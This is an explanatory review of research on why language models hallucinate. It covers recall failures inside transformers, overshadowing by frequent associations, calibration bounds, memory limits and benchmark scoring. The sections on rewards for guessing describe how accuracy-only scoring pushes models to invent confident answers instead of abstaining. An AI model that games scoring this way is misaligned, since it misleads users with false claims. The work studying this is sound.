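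The table below uses invented scores to show how a wrong but common answer can get the highest total. Sony stands for a well-known company that often appears as an owner in text about music.

| Contribution | Apple, full enrichment | Sony, full enrichment | Apple, weak enrichment | Sony, weak enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Relation heads | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
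| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| MLP layers, final position | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

With full enrichment, Apple leads by 1.0. If these were the only two possible tokens, Apple's probability would be e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴), or 73%. With weak enrichment, the subject heads and mixed heads contribute less, while the other contributions stay the same. Sony leads by 0.3 and has a probability of 57%. The heads that read the subject still favour Apple, but too weakly to outweigh the general preference for Sony.

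Strong enrichment doesn't rule out errors either. Dr. Dre co-founded Beats, so a subject head might strongly raise the score for "Dre" even though the prompt is about the company's owner. In that case the early layers would have retrieved plenty of information about the company, and the error would come from selecting the wrong attribute.

### Sorting errors by the step that failed

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for both kinds of failure in real errors. They gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts to Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, which answered 50%, 25% and 27% correctly.

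For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to every MLP output at the subject's last token and noted the best rank the true object reached in any layer. If the object never entered the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 tokens for Llama-2 and 502 for the others), they classified the error as an enrichment failure. If it did, they assumed the model had retrieved the object and classified the error as an extraction failure. By this rule, extraction failures made up 78% of the errors in Llama-2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J.

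To check the classification by patching, they added noise to the subject's tokens until the model shifted towards the true object, then swapped single activations between the noisy run and the original one. In enrichment failures, most of the activations with large effects came from lower MLP layers at the subject. In extraction failures, they came mainly from upper attention layers just before the answer. These locations are consistent with the steps in correct recall.

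The two groups also differed in how strongly the model's input vectors associated the subject with the two objects. In extraction failures, both associations were strong, and the one with the wrong object was stronger (1.69 against 1.17). In enrichment failures, both were weaker (0.81 against 0.47). Noise also corrected enrichment failures less often, with 86% of the noise samples failing to make the model rank the true object higher, compared with 45% for extraction failures. Yu and colleagues write that the model is less certain when enrichment fails, but their own averages show slightly lower entropy, which means more certainty, for enrichment failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76).

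The patching results are stronger evidence that two kinds of failure exist than the percentages are of how common each kind is. The rule takes the true object's best rank across all layers and counts it as retrieved if that rank is in the top 1%, but a token ranked 300th is hardly a retrieved answer. If the ranks in Llama-2's 32 layers were random and independent, the true object would enter the top 1% at least once in 28% of cases (1 − 0.99³²). Real layers aren't independent, but some extraction failures could still be errors in which the model retrieved little of use. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment failures than Pythia because it lacks general knowledge, but GPT-J answered slightly more prompts correctly. The difference may instead arise because the logit lens works differently in the two models.

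Yu and colleagues then built a repair aimed at both steps. They fine-tuned each model on questions it had answered wrongly, adding two terms to the usual training objective. One rewards selected MLP layers for raising the right answer, and the other rewards selected attention layers for favouring it over the model's earlier wrong answer:

loss = usual loss − λ [Σ log p_MLP(right) + Σ log (p_attention(right) / p_attention(wrong))]

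The probabilities come from applying the logit lens to each layer's output, and λ sets the strength of the two terms. The table shows results on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. The first two rows give accuracy on reworded versions of the training questions, and the last two give the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct.

| Natural Questions | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
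|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions, ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8% | 37.9% | 34.4% |
| Reworded questions, targeted repair | 47.6% | 46.9% | 43.8% |
| Correct answers kept, ordinary fine-tuning | 82.3% | 89.9% | 86.0% |
| Correct answers kept, targeted repair | 95.5% | 92.4% | 89.4% |

The repair also beat ordinary fine-tuning on reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, although another method did slightly better for Pythia (46.6% against 45.9%). On Natural Questions, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 6 to 9 percentage points and damaged less of what the models already got right. But the training had supplied the answers to these questions, and the repaired models still missed more than half of them when the wording changed. The experiment shows that training both steps helps to teach particular facts, but not that the repaired models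 look up other facts more reliably.

### Competition from more frequent associations

A wrong answer may have the stronger association because part of the prompt appeared with it more often in the training text. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, give the example of a successful singer, born in New York, whose name begins with "El". The right answer is Elvis Crespo, but a model may ignore the birthplace and complete the name as Elton John. If the prompt adds that the singer never watched *The Lion King*, Elton John becomes even more likely, because he wrote songs for the film.

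Sun and colleagues call such a trigger a subsequence: some of the prompt's tokens in their original order, but not necessarily next to each other. They define the association between a trigger s and an output o as

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o given s) / P(o)]

If a trigger makes an output 20 times more likely than usual, Ψ is log 20, or about 3. If the triggers act independently, the log probability of an output is its usual log probability plus the Ψ of each trigger. This resembles the sum of scores in Pythia, but the contributions come from pieces of the prompt instead of parts of the model. Independence is a strong assumption for pieces that share words, and Sun and colleagues offer this part of their account as intuition.

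They tested the idea on known hallucinations by Llama-70B and Olmo-7B, in tasks such as writing biographies and citing research. For each hallucination, they searched for the half of the prompt's tokens that best triggered the false output. They kept those tokens, replaced the rest with random or generated text, and ran the model again. The same false output returned in 46.5% of runs for Llama-70B and 42.5% for Olmo-7B. Tokens chosen by the next-best method reproduced it in 19.8% and 27.5% of runs, respectively.

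Olmo's training text is public, so the researchers could check what share of the documents containing a trigger also contained the false output. This share correlated strongly (0.72) with how often the trigger reproduced the error. The correlation suggests that these errors reflect real patterns in the training text, but it can't show that the co-occurrence caused them.

To control the training data, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial statements built from random tokens. The models' task resembled learning "Happy New Year" from many examples and "Happy Groundhog Day" from few. The two phrases share "Happy", and the next word determines the right ending. Overshadowing occurs when a model continues "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", combining two correct phrases from the training data into a false one.

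The researchers varied the ratio P of common to rare statements from 2:1 to 100:1. They measured overshadowing as the probability of the common ending after the rare cue, divided by its probability after the common cue. This relative rate followed

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. On this law, each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount, so going from 5:1 to 10:1 does as much harm as going from 50:1 to 100:1. It can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without bound and the error rate can't. The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary language and used the law to predict their error rates. The predictions were off by 8.0% on average, relative to the actual rate.

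Overshadowing also increased with model size and with the length of the shared text relative to the distinguishing words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise more readily from the common pattern. But they kept the training data the same for every model size, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text, so the result doesn't imply that larger models hallucinate more in practice.

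Overshadowing can affect a fact that isn't rare if a competing fact is much more common. It often leaves some trace of the right answer. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), proposes detecting it by deleting a condition from the prompt and checking whether the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues use the same comparison to correct answers. They take each token's log probability given the full prompt and subtract its log probability when the neglected words are removed, which amplifies whatever small effect those words had. On their own test of overshadowing, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2 7B from 20.8% to 46.8% without changing its weights.

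### Evidence from newer models

The detailed accounts of recall come mostly from studies of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, all released before 2024. Newer models may rely on different components. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations more in attention. The general sequence of recall could still hold in Qwen, but a repair designed for GPT-J might target the wrong layers there.

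Most of these experiments also scored only the first token of the answer. That is enough for "Apple", but an answer such as "the Boardwalk club" takes several tokens, and each token the model writes becomes a cue for the next. A model could correctly begin a name with "El" but wrongly finish it with "ton John", and a first-token test would miss the error.

There is some evidence of competition inside newer open models. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) studied models including OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. In one example, "Elon" and "tech" lead a model to Elon Musk when the prompt describes the less famous Elon Ganor. They estimated what share of the active associations supported the correct reading of a prompt, and hallucination rates were lower where this share was higher (a correlation of −0.863). However, they devised this measure themselves. Their layer-by-layer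 examples also concern ambiguous words, such as "bass" in a prompt about a concert, which a model could misread as the fish. These examples therefore provide little evidence about how the models look up facts.

The evidence for commercial models is behavioural. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 without web search. Each of the 2,925 questions gave a description that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked which of the two it was. The researchers ran each model with less and more thinking (text it writes before its final answer), and error rates across these eight settings ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no rate exceeded 3.4%, and six of the eight settings produced no errors. The models therefore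 had difficulty mainly with retrieving and using stored facts, rather than with comparing the candidates.

The researchers also asked the models directly about the deciding fact, in a separate question for each scientist. In 36 to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both direct questions correctly. With less thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both direct questions correctly. With more thinking, its error rate fell to 6.2%. The extra thinking made little difference to GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini.

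These errors look like extraction failures, but confirming that would require access to the models' activations. They don't fit the simplest version of the frequency explanation, in which a model tends to output the more famous name. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of all questions, but in only 45 to 57% of the errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that the competition is between specific associations, such as a scientist's link to a particular award or institution. That would be closer to the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, which varied the frequency of competing statements. Hu and colleagues couldn't count how often such associations occurred, because the training data of most commercial models is secret.

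A second set of 500 questions suggests that this kind of competition extends beyond stored facts. The questions are modelled on a well-known puzzle that asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer "walk", presumably because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to be there. On similar everyday choices, Gemini answered wrongly in 3.6% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek in 36.4%, even though the prompt stated the deciding condition.

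## What happens when a fact was never stored

When a fact was never stored in the weights, whether the model can still answer correctly depends on the kind of fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) separates systematic facts from arbitrary ones. "572 < 120523" is systematic, because a model that has learned how numbers work can judge it without having read it. A birthday is arbitrary, because a model can't work out Adam Kalai's from a thousand other people's birthdays or from everything else about him. It can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates (ignoring leap years) are wrong.

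Many facts are partly predictable. A model can't work out the venue of the first Oasis gig from a rule, but if it associates the band with Manchester, it can rule out clubs in other cities. Kalai and Vempala exclude predictable facts from their analysis. They treat what someone had for lunch as arbitrary, unless the person eats the same lunch every day.

A language model can generate false statements when a fact was never stored because pretraining trains it to predict likely text. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful even though it has no record of what the user ate. But a program that generates whole sentences from the same probabilities will describe plausible lunches that nobody had. Predictions of this kind can be good and still be mostly false when a model presents them as facts.

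### Generating and judging

Kalai and colleagues made the argument precise by comparing two tasks: generating a true statement, and judging whether a given statement is true. They assume training text with no errors in it. Let V be the set of plausible true statements and E the set of plausible false ones. In the judging test, half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random picks from E. To use a language model as the judge, accept any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Then

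err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and err_judge is the share of test statements it misjudges. δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice the statement's weight in the test. If it rejects true statements, a calibrated model must still give all the rejected statements together the right total probability. Because there are few true statements and each rejected one gets at most 1/|E|, most of that probability falls on false statements.

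In a simple example without abstention, a model has never read one person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as invalid. The model classifies only the true date incorrectly, but that date makes up half the test, so err_judge is 1/2. No date is accepted, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

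A model can avoid errors only by being badly calibrated, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything. Pretraining tends to push this miscalibration, δ, towards zero, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling them would lower the training loss. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. A system that answers only from a database and a calculator, and abstains on everything else, never hallucinates.

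### Facts seen once

How often such a model errs depends on how many facts its training text left out. Nobody can count those directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them: the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. To see why, remove one item at random. The rest of the sample lacks it only if it appeared once. For N mentions of facts in the training text, the singleton rate is

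sr = (facts mentioned exactly once) / N

Suppose the text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%. About 20% of further mentions from the same kind of text would then concern people whose birthdays the model has never read, and a calibrated model that doesn't abstain gets nearly all of these wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

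err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With |E| = 364 and δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate in this example is 18.0%. With the same singleton rate, the bound falls to 7.7% for 1 million mentions and below zero for 10,000, where it rules out no error rate. Some calibrated model can provably keep its error rate to about 20% in the first example, so the bound there is close to the best possible.

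The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If the other 80 million mentions are about 1 million well-known people, then 20 million of the 21 million people in the text, or 95%, have their birthday mentioned only once. The model could memorise all 20 million of those birthdays and the bound would still hold, because they are used only to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text.

The theory's definition of truth is also narrow. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in Kalai and Vempala's original framework is a statement that the document distribution can produce. If that distribution is Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination.

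Where the text repeats a fact, the singleton rate is near zero and the bound does not imply that models will make errors. This fits country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. But models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references appear on publishers' sites, on authors' pages and in other people's bibliographies. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. Kalai and Vempala suggested that one possible cause is limited capacity, which may prevent a model from storing a fact even if it appeared several times in the training text.

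### How much a model can hold

One bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled sets of facts and measured how many bits of knowledge the models could store. They report a limit of about 2 bits per parameter (a parameter is one weight), even after rounding each weight to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365), so the model could store about 1.6 billion birthdays, not counting the names.

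Later measurements differ. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which leaves nothing to generalise from, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 for small transformers that memorised random labels. The figure evidently depends on the data, the training and how researchers count memorised bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a working range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. That estimate is far less optimistic than Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison with Wikipedia.

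Whether a model stores an obscure fact depends on how much memory it devotes to that fact during training, not just on its total capacity. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, yet it has about 600 billion parameters, and at 2 bits per parameter it could easily fit one more date. The leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested had encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the test. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the name of the source website in front of each training document, their models stored considerably more, because they learned which sites were rich in knowledge and prioritized them.

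### Why scarce memory produces false positives

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that in an idealised setting, a model that is short of memory uses it poorly if it forgets some facts and recognises that it doesn't have them.

In Guo and Li's setting, a small, random selection from a very large set of plausible claims are facts. Training covers every fact, and anything else counts as false, so there are none of the unseen facts that Kalai's bound depends on. The model must give each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact, a task they call membership testing. Engineers face the same problem when they want to check whether an item is on a list without storing the whole list. They often use a Bloom filter, which stores a few bits per item. Every item on the list passes the filter, and some items that aren't on the list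 pass by accident.

The theorem gives the smallest memory that achieves a given accuracy. If μ_F is the distribution of scores for facts and μ_N the distribution for false claims, the minimum number of bits per fact is

KL(μ_F‖μ_N) = Σ μ_F(x) log₂ [μ_F(x) / μ_N(x)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when facts often get scores that false claims rarely get. Guo and Li then looked for the distributions that use the least memory under log loss, which pretraining also uses. The penalty for a score x is −ln x on a fact and −ln(1 − x) on a false claim. In the only optimum, every fact gets the same high score, a fraction q of the false claims also gets that score, and all other false claims get 0. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so each extra bit per fact halves the share of false claims that pass as facts.

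The table compares this with two alternatives, using scores chosen so that all three have the same loss on false claims.

| Use of memory | Bits per fact | Loss on false claims | Loss on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory: every claim scores 0.44 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Forgetting: half the facts score 0.99, with 1.6% of false claims; everything else scores 0.40 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Optimum: all facts score 0.90, with 25% of false claims; everything else scores 0 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

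Forgetting some facts leads to a high log loss because the model can't tell a forgotten fact from a huge number of false claims. It can't give these claims a score of 0, since log loss is infinite for a fact with that score, so it has to give them all a middling score. In the optimal solution, the model applies a check that takes little memory and that every fact passes. It can then reject with certainty any claim that fails, but a minority of false claims also pass.

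If we apply this loosely to birthdays, 5 bits per person would let through 1 in 32 false dates, or about 11 of the 364. The true date would be one of roughly a dozen with the same high score. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold that removes the false dates also removes the true one.

This result depends on log loss. If the model only has to accept or reject each claim, and is scored on how many mistakes of each kind it makes, forgetting becomes a reasonable option. With 2 bits per fact, a model could accept every fact and 25% of false claims, or reject half the facts and accept only 1.6% of false claims. But in the limit of a very large set of claims, a model with finite memory can't reduce false acceptances to zero unless it rejects everything.

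Guo and Li's experiments come close to the predicted trade-off. They trained two-layer transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Most strings outside this set scored near 0, but some scored as high as those in it. With one parameter per string, the model's scores required about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same losses. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 invented ID numbers or real ISBNs (book identification numbers), using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. Twelve such runs required 14 to 22% more information than the minimum. When the training gave little weight to facts, the scores spread out instead of gathering at two points as predicted.

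All of these models classified strings as true or false, and they learned from labelled examples that included false ones. An ordinary language model generates answers and rarely sees false claims marked as false. The theorem also doesn't specify how much memory a large model uses for a given kind of fact, such as article titles. Guo and Li argue that it may be little, because learning grammar and reasoning reduces the training loss more and so takes priority. Their LoRA runs stored at most about 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, well below the usual estimates of capacity, but LoRA trains only a small add-on to a frozen model, so this is weak evidence about pretraining. If they are right, the theorem could explain the invented references that the singleton rate can't.

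### Unknown facts as missing basins

*Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) proposes a different account, based on the model's activations. In some associative-memory networks, the network's state moves downhill on an energy landscape until it reaches a minimum. Each stored pattern has a minimum, and the states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. The paper proposes that facts in a language model's weights form such basins in the space of its hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream). On this account, an unknown fact has no basin, and the state drifts while the final layer keeps producing confident text.

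They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the five-digit codes of 1,600 invented entities, again with LoRA. For each entity they averaged the final-layer vectors over several wordings of the question to get a basin centre, mᵢ. For a new question with final vector h, they computed the distance to the nearest centre:

margin = minᵢ ‖h − mᵢ‖

The margin was below 32 for entities in the training set and above 104 for entities the model had never seen. The researchers compared the margin with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. About 13% of the hallucinated codes had almost zero entropy, meaning the model put nearly all its probability on one digit. To catch every hallucination, they would have had to refuse 99.5% of the correct answers if they used entropy, but none if they used the margin.

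A similar result held on 196 ordinary factual questions without any added training. The margin separated right from wrong answers perfectly, whereas entropy ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one only 62% of the time (50% would be chance). The margin scored 86% on TruthfulQA and did worse on adversarial reasoning questions. It also missed many of the errors that occurred when the prompt contradicted a stored fact.

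About half of the questions about unknown entities still ended up in the basin of some other entity (31 of the 60 that the researchers followed), and the model was more confident in those cases. The invented codes matched real stored codes 17 to 21 times as often as chance would predict. This resembles the toy memory that answered for a band it had never stored. But only about 16% of the matching codes belonged to the nearest entity, and Liang and colleagues attributed the rest to a bias in the output layer. Associative memories can also have minima that belong to no stored pattern. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory that retrieves every stored pattern exactly and still has extra minima where basins overlap. That memory is not a language model, and Liang and colleagues didn't show that language models have such minima.

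The margin separates facts from hallucinations without contradicting Guo and Li's theorem about scarce memory, because it uses a lot of extra memory. It requires a list of basin centres, which for 1,600 entities comes to about 3.3 million numbers outside the model. Needing this list also makes the method hard to use on a model whose stored facts nobody has listed. The margin doesn't show whether a model itself detects that it lacks a fact.

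Liang and colleagues report that, across 12 models with 0.36 to 14 billion parameters, larger models hallucinated less, but a larger share of their hallucinations were highly confident. This share roughly followed exp(−c/Δ), where Δ is the average gap between the scores of the top two tokens on wrong answers and c is a constant, about 5.9. A gap of 2 gives a share of 5%, and a gap of 6 gives 37%. They didn't test larger models, so the trend may not continue in leading models.

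### Rewards for guessing

When a model lacks a fact, its training can determine whether it says "I don't know" or invents an answer. In Liang's experiment, the original model correctly refused questions about unknown entities. After the researchers trained it on codes, with no examples of refusal, it invented a code instead.

Kalai and colleagues blame the usual scoring, under which a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

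p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. So a penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, 3 points above 75%, and 9 points above 90%.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a blind guess at a birthday) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
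| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Scoring this way can change which model ranks higher. They report that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is slightly better by accuracy, but if each error loses 1 point, it averages −0.51 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini averages −0.04.

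In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a simple fix, in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They tried it on four leading models from late 2025. Each cell below gives the score without the fix, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated in the prompt |
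|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The fix raised every score that penalised errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For GPT-5, these figures imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell by 7 percentage points.

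Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and withhold uncertain answers elsewhere. They concede that real users rarely state one. The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy penalises a useful fix, but it doesn't show how much hallucination comes from past training towards accuracy. Measuring that would require training the same model under different scoring rules.

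### Which errors each explanation covers

Scoring explains errors that better storage can't prevent. A private person's birthday might not appear in any text, so even a model with unlimited memory would have to choose between guessing and abstaining. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing. Results from prompts that state a penalty for wrong answers are direct evidence that models can withhold some of them. Grok 4's score without the fix rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt mentioned the penalty, though its weights, and therefore its stored facts, were the same.

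Models get a capital city right and an obscure birthday wrong because the capital has more support in the training text. Scoring that rewards guessing doesn't explain the difference, since the incentive to guess is the same for both. It also doesn't explain why base models hallucinate before any developer has rewarded a guess, or why models produce particular falsehoods, such as the stored codes that turned up as answers for unknown entities.

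Errors that persist despite a penalty are the hardest to attribute to a cause. When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the fix, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. They were overconfident, possibly because of years of training towards accuracy. Limited memory could have the same effect if false claims get the same internal score as facts, because a penalty can discourage a guess only if the model is less confident in it than in a fact. GPT-5's remaining 14% of wrong answers, with the fix and no stated penalty, probably include false associations that the model produces reliably, since a model that picks at random among many possible answers would rarely give the same one twice.

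## Facts that are stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile to measure how often models fail to recall facts they have encoded. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, giving about 4.5 million answers.

### Ten questions about one fact

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Wikipedia mentions Love and Money first, so the band is the subject and Paterson is the object. The ten questions are of four kinds:

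- Two encoding prompts give the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. One asks the model to continue the text, and the other replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist.
- Two direct questions ask for Paterson without the passage, once in words close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday language.
- Two reverse questions ask for the band, in the same two styles.
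- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the direct and reverse questions with four options each.

A separate language model graded the answers. If c of the eight answers to question q are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

Answers too vague to grade don't count. A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding prompts. It knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four direct and reverse questions. The researchers measured encoding only without thinking, because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. They measured knowledge both ways, which gives five profiles:

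- Direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Recall failure: the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- Inference without encoding: the model doesn't encode the fact but knows it with thinking. It may have worked out the answer or guessed it, or the encoding prompts may have missed a fact that it had stored.

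The table gives percentages of all facts, except in the last column, which divides direct recall by the share encoded.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Direct recall, share of encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47% |
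| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall 26% of all facts, and GPT-5 did the same for 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 12% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but did worse on both encoding and recall.

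In the Gemma 3 series, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to about 32%. Recall failures became more common because the larger models had encoded many more facts that they could then fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall rose from 6% to 47% (last column of the table), even though the additional facts were presumably more obscure. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily have better access to what it stores. In this series, however, the larger models seem to have been better at both storing facts and recalling them.

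### Rare facts and reverse questions

For the leading models in WikiProfile, recalling rare facts was a larger problem than storing them, although researchers have usually taken poor performance on such facts as a sign that models didn't store them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points.

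This may be because models retrieve more common associations instead of rare facts unless the prompt includes extra cues, such as those in the Wikipedia passage. WikiProfile can't confirm this explanation because it examined only the models' answers.

Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. But in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models do link the two names in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. (Why training in one order leaves the other order weak is a separate question.)

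The multiple-choice evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can rule out some options without knowing the answer. For example, one wrong option for the reverse question about Paterson is Friends Again, which appears in the question as the other musicians' former band. A model could rule it out without storing anything about Paterson. Picking the right band shows some association between the names, but the model may not have stored the whole fact in both directions.

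Wording mattered much less than direction. The researchers made 104 comparisons between Wikipedia-like and everyday phrasing, across all models and question types, and found no significant difference. But they compared overall success rates, so a model could still answer some questions only in the Wikipedia-like wording and a similar number only in the everyday wording.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

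A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two prompts, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes four out of four. This difference would create a gap between the facts encoded and the facts known even if recalling a fact were no harder than completing the passage. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any prompt about any fact, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. It will encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%, a gap of 33 points, which is about the same as GPT-5's.

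Real results for the same fact aren't independent, so the definitions probably explain less than that. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which ask for the same name as the encoding prompts. GPT-5 failed these for 17% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 35% when it also had to pass the reverse questions. Requiring both directions therefore accounts for about half of GPT-5's gap. Even the 17% is somewhat inflated, because GPT-5 had to pass both wordings of the direct question but only one of the encoding prompts.

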